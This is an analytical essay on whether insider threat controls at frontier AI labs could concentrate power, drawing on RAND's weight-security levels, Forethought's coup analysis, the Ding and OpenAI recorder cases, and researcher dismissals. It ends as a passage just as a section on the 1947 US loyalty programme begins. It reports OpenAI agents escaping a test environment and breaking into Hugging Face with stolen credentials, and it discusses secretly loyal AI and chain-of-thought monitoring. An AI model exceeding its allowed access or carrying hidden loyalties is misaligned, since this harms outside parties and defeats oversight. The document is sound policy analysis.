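# Could insider threat controls at frontier AI labs become tools of power concentration?

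## What insider threat controls are and how they could shift power

Insider threat controls are measures an organisation takes to stop insiders, the people with authorised access to its systems, premises or secrets, from stealing, sabotaging or spying. Insiders include engineers, contractors and the chief executive. The controls include vetting, limits on access, monitoring and investigation. Armies, intelligence services and weapons laboratories have used them for decades. The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI developers or labs, are now building up their own. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

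Frontier AI labs hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The weights are very valuable and fit on a few disks, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The labs' leaders also need their employees' cooperation, and a system that can pick out a spy among those employees might also pick out someone who objects to what the company, or a government, wants to do with its AI. Insider threat controls could therefore help bring about power concentration, in which a small group gains power over others and courts, legislatures, boards, staff or rivals can no longer check it. The controls could also help prevent such concentration, and much depends on which ones a lab uses and who runs them.

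### From job application to dismissal

Insider threat controls begin during hiring, when the employer verifies applicants' identities. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that people using false identities have sought jobs there and will probably continue to do so. Background checks can cover much more than identity. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about the labs' search for investigators, reports that the security chief of the camera maker Verkada recommends more extensive checks for companies with national security work. He advises them to examine applicants' finances and social media, use a polygraph where necessary, and repeat the financial checks after hiring. His advice doesn't show what the labs do, and Anthropic says only that its vetting is strict.

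A new employee's badge and account give access to only some rooms and systems. Under the rule of least privilege, nobody gets more access than their job needs. Compartments split up a secret so that few people know all of it. OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" inside its offices. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Constantin.

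Most of what the employee then does on a company machine leaves a record. Three kinds of software use those records, and their acronyms appear in the labs' job adverts. SIEM (security information and event management) pools logs from across the company in one place. DLP (data loss prevention) scans for sensitive files being sent outside the company, for example to a private email account. UEBA (user and entity behaviour analytics) compares people's activity with their usual behaviour and raises an alert when it changes suddenly, for example when an engineer who usually opens twenty files a day opens two thousand.

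Alerts go to an investigator. Huxiu describes an OpenAI advert for a senior investigator who would run inquiries lasting months, using logs, device forensics, access records and interviews. The investigator would work with the personnel, legal and IT departments and, if necessary, the police. Candidates need eight years' experience and a US security clearance, which is government approval to access classified information. The base salary is about $230,000 to $500,000. In early 2024 OpenAI had advertised for a more junior investigator with three years' experience. Anthropic's equivalent, the internal risk investigator, works through technical alerts and holds "sensitive interviews" with staff.

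The company then decides whether to close the case, call the police or dismiss the employee. Most private-sector employees in the United States work at will, so an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, without first proving its suspicion to anyone outside the company.

### Controls on actions and controls on persons

Some of these controls restrict actions. The clearest example is the two-person rule, which prevents anyone, whatever their rank, from carrying out a given action alone. If copying the model weights requires two people's approval, neither a thief nor the chief executive can copy them without a second person's help. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave a server has a similar effect. Neither control requires anyone to judge another person's character.

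Background checks, polygraphs, interviews and behavioural alerts are controls on persons. Somebody has to use what they reveal to judge who is trustworthy. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what AI security can learn from the vetting of people, breaks trustworthiness down into benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. It defines benign intentions as intending to act in the best interests of you or your organisation, which could come to mean agreeing with the organisation's leaders. The paper also defines an insider more narrowly than is usual in this field, as a person who betrays trust, so calling someone an insider already judges them to have betrayed it.

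Judging people means wrongly flagging some innocent ones as threats, and these false positives far outnumber the real thieves when thieves are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, including five thieves, and its screening catches four of the thieves but also flags 2% of everyone else. It will flag about 100 innocent people along with the four thieves. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similarly lopsided result. Someone then has to choose which of the flagged people to pursue, and has a lot of room to choose for reasons other than catching thieves.

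Martin and Mercer write that many of the customs and practices personnel security relies on have little empirical support. They also report that most known insiders turned against their employer after joining it, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Hiring checks will miss most of those who turned later, so an employer who takes the finding seriously will want to keep monitoring staff for as long as they work there.

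Several controls fall between restricting actions and targeting individuals. A list of people who may access the weights restricts an action, but whoever writes the list chooses who is on it. A log covers everyone equally, but an investigator can use it to target one person by pulling only that person's entries.

### Why AI developers want them

The usual reference point is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for it, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. A thief who has a model's weights needs little more than computing power and knowledge of its design to run it without restrictions or monitoring. RAND therefore described five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a developer could expect to stop.

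| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Main measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, access logs, basic security training |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Logs of all sensitive interactions; no defence designed against insiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider threat programme, automatic detection of unusual activity |
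| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | An advanced insider threat programme, occasional integrity tests of employees, vetting of investors and others with influence |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone |

RAND's threat model for level 2 excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Experts broadly agreed on the lower levels but disagreed increasingly about the higher ones, particularly over how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. To ease the dispute, RAND suggested building interfaces that let researchers work with the weights but not easily copy them, so that a lab could restrict copying instead of excluding people.

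Model weights are easier to protect than the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND levels to this knowledge. Its central recommendation is to compartmentalize the knowledge, and its top two levels include vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A two-person lock can't protect what staff remember, so the more a lab's lead rests on what they know, the more its security has to rest on controls on the staff themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among its priorities, though not among the ten its experts rated most important. Proposals for government clearances at the labs would go further.

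Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, and OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, according to Revelio Labs workforce data that Reuters compiled for *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. The hiring figures probably overstate the growth in staff monitoring, since some counterintelligence jobs deal with outside threats. Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineers, for instance, track foreign hacking groups.

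Some of the pressure came from employees. Staff at OpenAI raised concerns about its security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026). After OpenAI found a hidden recorder in a conference room in autumn 2026, researchers called for tighter limits on staff access (DiMolfetta and Croxton, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, 2026).

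Prosecutors have proved one theft in court. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a Justice Department press release of January 2026, summarises the trial evidence against Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's custom chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

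In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government or that Ding meant to give the government the secrets (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

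The case is good evidence that labs need some controls. The uploads went on for about a year, so whatever monitoring Google had did not stop them in time. A two-person rule for model weights would not have stopped them either, because Ding took documents. In the split verdict, the files could prove the copying, but a judge rejected the claim about whom he meant to serve. When a company's own investigator forms a view of an employee's allegiance, usually no judge reviews it before the employee is dismissed.

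### The argument that controls concentrate power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 study by the research group Forethought, identifies three factors that raise the risk of a few people using AI to seize control of a state. For all three, the study assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack.

- **Singular loyalty.** Even dictators today rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. Leaders could replace these people with AI systems that obey only them.
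- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could build AI systems that appear to serve the public or the law while covertly serving one person, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the models they help to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves, and could demand this "on security or productivity grounds".

Employees are an obstacle to all three. They do the work that AI systems would have to take over, they are the people most likely to notice tampering, and they know what the newest models can do. The worry about insider threat controls builds on this and has four premises.

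1. *Leaders need their staff to cooperate.* A chief executive who wants a secretly loyal model needs engineers to train it, or at least needs them not to notice. This holds only while people do the work. Forethought expects automation to wear it away, which makes the years before full automation the ones in which staff count most.
2. *Staff who can refuse or speak out are therefore a check.* Refusal usually takes numbers. A whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, a legislature, an overseer or the public, can act alone.
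3. *Controls on persons let whoever runs them find and remove such staff.* An engineer preparing a report to a regulator opens unfamiliar files, saves copies and contacts outsiders. So does a thief, and the same software raises the same alert. The company can then dismiss the engineer for mishandling information, and the charge may even be accurate.
4. *Leaders are often exempt.* They direct the security team and it does not investigate them, so the monitoring runs downwards only.

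If all four premises hold, a lab that strengthens its controls on people also weakens one of the few checks on its own leadership, whether or not anyone intends that. The premises do not show that any lab has taken advantage of this.

Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a lab had misused its insider threat controls. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote to its board that the company was doing far too little to keep foreign powers from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 and gave leaking as the reason, while he called the dismissal political, according to Huxiu. OpenAI's explanation describes an ordinary breach of the rules, while Aschenbrenner's describes a pretext, a stated security reason that hides the real reason for punishing someone. The public record looks much the same either way. Settling the question would take independent review,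 in which someone the decision-maker can neither appoint nor dismiss examines the security decision.

The best recent evidence on whether leaders are exempt from insider threat controls comes from the chipmaker Nvidia. American intelligence officials raised alarms about the relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom they believe China's Ministry of State Security had recruited. Ma reports that Huang nevertheless kept his access to President Trump and senior officials, and that the scandal ended his tenure as chief executive in November 2026. Nvidia's board does not think that company or national secrets leaked, and China denies any espionage. Huxiu quotes a recruiter of security chiefs who says that security teams have no veto and executives do what they like. This is an industry insider's impression, and Meta's rule for visiting vice-presidents shows that seniority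 does not always grant access. Still, a vice-president has superiors who can enforce such a rule, unlike a chief executive, who answers only to the board.

### The argument that controls prevent concentration

Weak controls can also concentrate power, among other dangers. A rogue insider could seize power with a company's AI without running the company. He could copy the weights and run the model somewhere with no restrictions or monitoring, or tamper with the model's training so that it serves him. Forethought points out that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, so one successful act of tampering might spread very far. A foreign state could also recruit such an insider, whose job would be easy in a lab where everyone can access everything.

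The strongest part of the argument is that leaders are insiders too. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties, above foreign adversaries and government officials, because a chief executive could order the work, and no other human would need to know once AI systems have replaced the engineers. The controls that would stop a rogue engineer would also stop the chief executive if hardware ensures that no one can alter a training run or extract the weights alone. Forethought therefore wants information security that holds against senior executives. Level 4 of RAND's scheme also includes vetting investors and others with influence. Logs that nobody can erase can help dissenters too, because a record of who changed a model and when is about the best evidence a whistleblower could hope for.

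On this view, removing the controls would mostly benefit the people who already have the widest access, in most companies the leaders and a few senior engineers, and would do little for ordinary staff.

The argument is convincing for controls on actions but much less so for controls on people. A two-person rule applies equally to a spy and a founder, but a behavioural alert about a founder goes to someone who works for him. At level 4, RAND wants a security team with the power to refuse compromises that others in the company request. That helps only if the chief executive cannot replace the team, and it creates another powerful group.

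Controls on actions can also concentrate power. Limiting access to model weights to the low tens of people makes theft harder, but it resembles the exclusive access that worries Forethought, including in how it is justified. RAND's copy-resistant interfaces help because they let many people use and inspect a model without being able to copy it, so a lab can protect its weights without hiding the model's capabilities from most of its staff.

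No lab could drop controls on individuals entirely, because so much of what it needs to protect is in people's heads. The open questions are how far the controls should go and who can overrule the people in charge of them.

### The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

The worry that insider threat controls could shift power to a lab's leaders depends on staff being able and willing to hold those leaders back. An episode at OpenAI tested how much power staff have. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board was responsible for holding the company to its mission of benefiting humanity, even against the wishes of its investors and chief executive.

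By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat.

The episode strongly supports the premise that leaders need their staff. OpenAI would have been worth little without its researchers, and the directors gave way within five days. There is much weaker support for the premise that staff are a check on leaders, because the employees used their leverage to undo a decision by the board that existed to oversee the chief executive, and he came out stronger. Their reasons were mixed. Many were loyal to Altman, the board had explained itself badly, and employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued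 the company at around $86 billion. A workforce can restrain a leader it has turned against, but it can just as easily protect a leader it likes from everyone else.

Stricter insider threat controls would have made no difference that weekend, because no investigator can remove 700 people. Controls on individuals matter more at an earlier stage, when only a handful of employees know about something. They could also gradually change the whole workforce. If a lab vets for loyalty and dismisses people who raise objections, after some years the remaining staff will be people who would sign a letter supporting the chief executive but never one opposing him. Each step would involve only a few people and would look from outside like an ordinary personnel matter. OpenAI made a decision of about that size in October 2026, when it dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation.

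## A hidden recorder and three dismissals at OpenAI, 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI suspected one of its engineers of hiding a recorder in a conference room that executives used. During the same period it dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of mishandling confidential information. No public evidence links the two matters. OpenAI took the engineer's case to the FBI, so a court will test the evidence against him, but it decided the researchers' case itself.

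| 2026 | The recorder | The dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | Alleged queries about executives' meetings begin (17 August) | OpenAI discloses that its AI agents broke into another company's servers (July); outside investigators publish a report on the break-in (late August) |
| 28 to 30 September | Someone installs the device, and OpenAI staff find it about two days later | |
| 1 October | | The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissals and OpenAI confirms them |
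| 5 October | A newly installed camera films the engineer in the room | |
| 8 and 9 October | The FBI arrests him (9 October) | The researchers publish an open letter (8 October) and OpenAI replies (9 October) |
| 13 October | Prosecutors unseal their complaint | |
| 19 October | A judge refuses to release him before trial | |
| 6 November | He pleads not guilty | |
| 24 November | The same judge releases him on bond | |

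### The recorder in the conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who joined OpenAI in July 2025, is accused of installing a hidden audio recorder there. He denies the charge and is presumed innocent. The case against him rests on a criminal complaint, which prosecutors summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI staff found the device on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. Its contents were encrypted. Meetings in that room often covered unreleased research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

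Some of the evidence predates the device. According to the complaint, Alfozan repeatedly asked a productivity tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and room calendars, and about where leaders and outside partners met. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) cites the BBC as dating these queries from 17 August to 16 September. One query read "list today's meeting in this room". Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join meetings in it, and had been at OpenAI for a year, whereas a new employee might ask some of these questions innocently.

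Between 24 and 30 September, someone also asked a chatbot how to build, test, hide and remotely control a recording device. The prompts covered speech-triggered recording, live listening through a browser and encrypting the memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On 27 and 28 September, the same account allegedly submitted prompts about the device OpenAI later found, including its MAC address, which identifies a single piece of network hardware. If so, whoever typed the prompts almost certainly had the recorder, or data from it, before OpenAI knew it existed.

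However, the account was associated with Alfozan's wife. Prosecutors connect it to him because it shared "multiple identifiers and attributes" with his own account, and a jury will have to decide how much that proves about who was using it.

The conference room had no camera when someone installed the device, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed him entering and apparently looking behind the television. Prosecutors say that he left a bag in another room the same day, and that OpenAI security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder.

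Together, this evidence makes a strong case on paper that Alfozan planted the device. The case about motive is weak, since the complaint does not explain what he wanted the recordings for.

OpenAI dismissed him and announced that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It also said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and identify the employee who planted it. His first lawyer, William Pernik, told the BBC that the allegations seemed out of character. Pernik promised to investigate what had happened and who was responsible, and asked the public to withhold judgment.

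### From a spy story to a single charge

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. They do not have to prove that he worked for anyone, but senior officials presented the arrest as a national security matter. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that it underscored the importance of winning a global race to superintelligence, and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, spoke of counterintelligence.

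The suggested foreign connection mattered most on 19 October, when Magistrate Judge Alex Tse considered whether to release Alfozan before trial. Prosecutors alleged that he was often in contact over WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for a job on a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" this person allegedly wrote in May, and Alfozan answered "100", according to the court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). He had booked one-way tickets to Riyadh for himself, his wife and their baby for 12 October. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail whatever the amount, which Tse compared to a blank cheque. Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court and kept him in custody, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*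 (2026) reports.

Much of this could be innocent. Governments openly recruit their citizens back from American technology companies, and consulates help nationals in jail. Prosecutors pointed out that a member of the Saudi military had rebooked the wife's flight after the first one was cancelled. The defence answered that he was her brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) relays from the Wall Street Journal. A planned departure two weeks after someone planted a recorder looks suspicious, but it would look equally suspicious whether Alfozan meant to serve a government, a future employer or himself.

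Five weeks later Tse changed his mind. The defence had filed a motion saying that prosecutors admitted they had found no new evidence for their theories that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said on 24 November. He set a $1 million bond, of which Alfozan must pay half and three old friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan must also wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

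Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which cites CNBC. They say many of the recordings involve what may be trade secrets. OpenAI dated the recorder behind the television to about 28 September, so earlier recordings must have come from another device or an earlier installation. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, so it also matters whether he took part in the ones recorded.

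Vince Chhabria, the judge who threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions, is also presiding over this case. On 17 November he set the trial for 20 January 2027 and said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). As in Ding's case, prosecutors have much more evidence about what the employee did than about whom he did it for.

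### Which controls worked

The recorder is good evidence that the insider threat to AI labs is real, whoever planted it. Someone got a microphone into a room where OpenAI's leaders discussed some of its most sensitive business, and the alleged recordings on Alfozan's computer suggest the eavesdropping went on for weeks. Model weights were apparently not involved, and limits on copying them would not have helped, because the secrets were in what people said.

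The case less clearly supports closer monitoring of staff. According to the Justice Department, OpenAI employees found the device, and the footage and logs then helped identify a suspect. A month of questions about executives' meetings did not stop anyone from planting it. Much simpler controls on actions might have, such as a lock that only authorised badges open, a camera in the room from the beginning, and regular searches for hidden devices.

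Alfozan had many foreign ties, including a position as venture partner at a Saudi investment firm, so closer vetting of employees with such ties would be a natural reaction. A screen that flags these ties would produce many false positives for each person who hides a microphone, because a large share of AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, and very many of them have relatives, job offers or friends in government at home.

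The chatbot evidence raises a newer problem, which is that an AI lab could search its own employees' private chats. Only the company that runs a chatbot, or someone who has obtained its records, can see that two accounts share identifiers and then read what their owners typed. The Justice Department does not name the chatbot or say how investigators got the prompts, and there may have been a warrant. But AI labs hold the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, who must include many of their own employees and their families. An ordinary employer can search an employee's work laptop. A lab could also, if its rules allowed it, find out what an employee had asked at home about employment lawyers, journalists or regulators. This would be very useful for catching someone who builds a recorder, and at least as useful for finding a whistleblower.

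### Three researchers and an outside investigation

The background to the dismissals was a security failure that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, was also involved. METR published a detailed report in late August.

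Outside investigators of this kind cannot search a lab's systems freely, so they depend on staff to explain what happened, find the logs and pass on documents. Korbak had that sort of role. He wrote on X that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI gave him no further details, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press story.

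Balesni worked with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper that he and Korbak wrote as lead authors with researchers from several labs and institutes, argued that developers can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and should take care not to lose this ability through changes in training. Work like this requires labs to exchange information. According to the open letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He wrote on X that, in his view, OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

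In the open letter, Wang and the other two denied having mishandled sensitive information. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Their main complaint was that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been integral to working there until the week before. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company and to preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models.

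OpenAI answered the next day. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It has also described the violations as repeated and as going beyond the researchers' work with outside evaluators. If so, Korbak's account is missing a lot, perhaps because OpenAI never told him the rest. Chan reports that the company also said its work depended on "a high degree of trust".

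OpenAI wrote those words on 9 October, the day the FBI arrested Alfozan and four days before the public heard of the recorder. Its leaders therefore had in mind a recent and alarming breach of trust that their readers didn't know about. The recorder is very unlikely to have caused the dismissals, though, because OpenAI staff found it on about 30 September and the company had investigated and dismissed the researchers by 1 October.

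There is a reasonable case for a strict policy. A lab gives evaluators access because it believes its own staff will share only what it has agreed to share. If individual researchers decide what an evaluator ought to see, the lab will probably let fewer evaluators in or route everything through lawyers. Some of the material could also be dangerous if misused, because a full account of how agents broke into a company's servers is partly a set of instructions for repeating the attack.

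The researchers' worry is also reasonable. People who work with outside evaluators send internal information out of the company as part of their job, which is the behaviour that leak-detection software looks for. They will set off more alerts than other staff and make more honest mistakes about what they can share. An investigator who wants to find a violation in their records probably can. If the company dismisses people for such violations without explaining what was allowed, it makes sense for the remaining staff to tell evaluators as little as possible.

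### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had a similar dispute two years earlier with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. He gave his side in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024.

Aschenbrenner said he showed his 2023 memo about weak security to colleagues and a few leaders, and sent it to about two board members after a serious security incident. HR then gave him a formal warning for doing so. In spring 2024 the company searched his digital records and a lawyer questioned him. OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety and security for comment. He said that he had first checked it and removed a sensitive detail, that sharing such drafts was normal at the time, and that the supposedly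 confidential part was a line about planning for very advanced AI by 2027 or 2028.

He also said OpenAI told him that it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. But a company spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and that OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

Aschenbrenner's case closely resembles that of the three researchers. In both, safety staff shared written material with outsiders and said they had removed the sensitive parts, while OpenAI called it a breach of confidentiality and denied that the dismissals were connected to the concerns they had raised. The comparison favours the 2026 researchers in one respect, because OpenAI had invited METR in, whereas Aschenbrenner chose his own readers. On the other hand, OpenAI says the 2026 violations were repeated and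 extended beyond evaluators.

Two similar disputes at one company might suggest that it habitually uses leak rules against critics. They might equally suggest that safety researchers break leak rules more often because they talk to outsiders more than other staff do. The second explanation must be at least partly true.

In a detail that the later case lacks, Aschenbrenner said that the lawyer asked him about his views on AI progress and government involvement, what he had done while the board was trying to remove Sam Altman, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. If he remembers this correctly, an inquiry into a leaked document had turned into a loyalty review, meaning an inquiry into a person's beliefs, associations or allegiance. His memo also shows that security and dissent are not always opposed, since he lost his job after using it to demand stronger protection against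 spies.

### Reactions in Washington and Brussels

House Democrats wrote a letter about the dismissals. They were in the minority in autumn 2026, and the minority generally cannot issue subpoenas, so they could ask OpenAI for its evidence but could not force the company to produce it.

Regulators had more power, but their inquiries concerned the behaviour of AI agents, not whether OpenAI treated the three researchers fairly. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, formally demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Union's AI Office asked both companies for information about agents that had hacked outside organisations, although lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers those events. Bot Mutiny notes both inquiries, citing reporting by Axios and Euronews. The inquiries could still touch on the researchers'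 treatment indirectly, since anyone who investigates the Hugging Face break-in will want to know what OpenAI's staff told METR and whether anyone tried to stop them.

Reuters found that some OpenAI employees had been asking for stronger security for years. Employees can consistently want both stronger security and the freedom to talk to evaluators. Locking a conference room, for example, does not hinder evaluators such as METR. The two wishes conflict only when a company tightens security by investigating people who share information, and OpenAI's leaders could choose which kind of control to strengthen.

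### What an outsider can conclude

Alfozan is accused of a crime and the three researchers of breaking company policy, yet he has much better means of defending himself. Prosecutors had to put a specific accusation in writing, with dates, and a judge independent of OpenAI could press them to hand over their files. Another judge said in open court that there was little evidence for the suggestion of spying, and let him go home. He got this review because the government wanted to lock him up. It did not cover his dismissal, which OpenAI decided alone.

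OpenAI, the researchers' employer, both investigated them and decided their cases. The bodies they appealed to are not clearly independent of the company. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI staff. The Safety and Security Committee is a board committee, so it is the best placed of the three to overrule management, but it mainly oversees the safety of models, not the fairness of dismissals. The researchers could also go to the press, as they did, or to court.

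It is also hard to see how OpenAI's leaders could break the rule that the researchers allegedly broke. A researcher who describes an unreleased model to an outsider has leaked, but a chief executive who describes it to an investor or a head of state has usually authorized that person to know. Even a policy that is fair on paper can therefore exempt the people who decide what is confidential.

So was the dismissal justified, or was it a pretext? The public statements barely help, and Bayes' rule shows why. It says how far a piece of evidence should shift someone's opinion:

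odds of pretext after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if it was a pretext ÷ chance of seeing it if the dismissal was justified)

A company with good reasons for the dismissals would announce that an investigation had found violations, deny that safety concerns played any part, and withhold the details, since publishing them could repeat the leak or invite a lawsuit. A company using a pretext would be about as likely to do the same, so such a statement barely changes the odds that the dismissals were justified. The researchers' denials are also weak evidence, because people who had broken the rules in good faith, or who did not think the rules applied to them, would deny wrongdoing just as firmly.

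If Korbak's account of the reason he heard is accurate, at least his dismissal was tied to contact with METR, which had investigated an embarrassing failure at OpenAI. News of the dismissals also came about a month after METR's report. Both facts make a pretext slightly more likely. But OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself and invited METR to investigate, which would be strange if it were determined to hide the problem. Dismissing three safety researchers so soon afterwards was also certain to attract attention, so a calculating management would probably have waited. This evidence is far from enough to settle whether the dismissals were pretextual.

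Better evidence surely exists, most of it in OpenAI's files.

| Evidence | Would suggest a justified dismissal | Would suggest a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy and the terms of METR's access | They clearly forbade what the researchers shared | They were vague, or OpenAI tightened them afterwards |
| The shared material | It contained secrets that METR or other recipients did not need | It was harmless, or the researchers had removed the sensitive parts |
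| The start of the investigation | A routine alert that would have flagged anyone | A manager's request to look into these three |
| Earlier warnings | Written warnings about the same conduct | None, or warnings about the views they expressed |
| Treatment of other staff | OpenAI dismissed others for similar breaches | Others, especially senior ones, kept their jobs |
| The people who decided | Had no stake in the METR report | Ran the work that the report criticised |

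METR knows what it received and what it had agreed to receive, so it could fill in part of this without OpenAI's help, although a confidentiality agreement may limit what it can disclose. The comparison with other staff is probably the most valuable row and the hardest for outsiders to complete, because companies do not publish lists of employees who broke a rule and kept their jobs.

Even a complete file might not settle whether the dismissals were deserved or a pretext, because they could be both. Suppose the researchers broke a clear rule, but OpenAI would have let a popular product engineer off with a warning for the same thing. OpenAI would then have retaliated against them even though the violation was real. Aschenbrenner describes almost exactly this when he says that OpenAI punished him because of the document and chose dismissal because of the memo. Somebody with access to the records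 therefore has to ask what OpenAI would have done to an employee who had shared the same material but never troubled management.

The investigators' questions would also be worth reading. If they asked which files the researchers sent, to whom and with whose permission, they were investigating a leak. Questions about company loyalty, like those Aschenbrenner says he was asked, cannot establish whether anyone sent a document outside the company.

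## The American federal loyalty programme, 1947 to 1960

The American government once routinely asked its employees questions about loyalty like those Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's lawyer asked him. From 1947, federal officials looked into the beliefs and associations of millions of civil servants and dismissed some on the word of informants whose names the accused never learned. Parallel programmes covered defence contractors' staff and merchant sailors.

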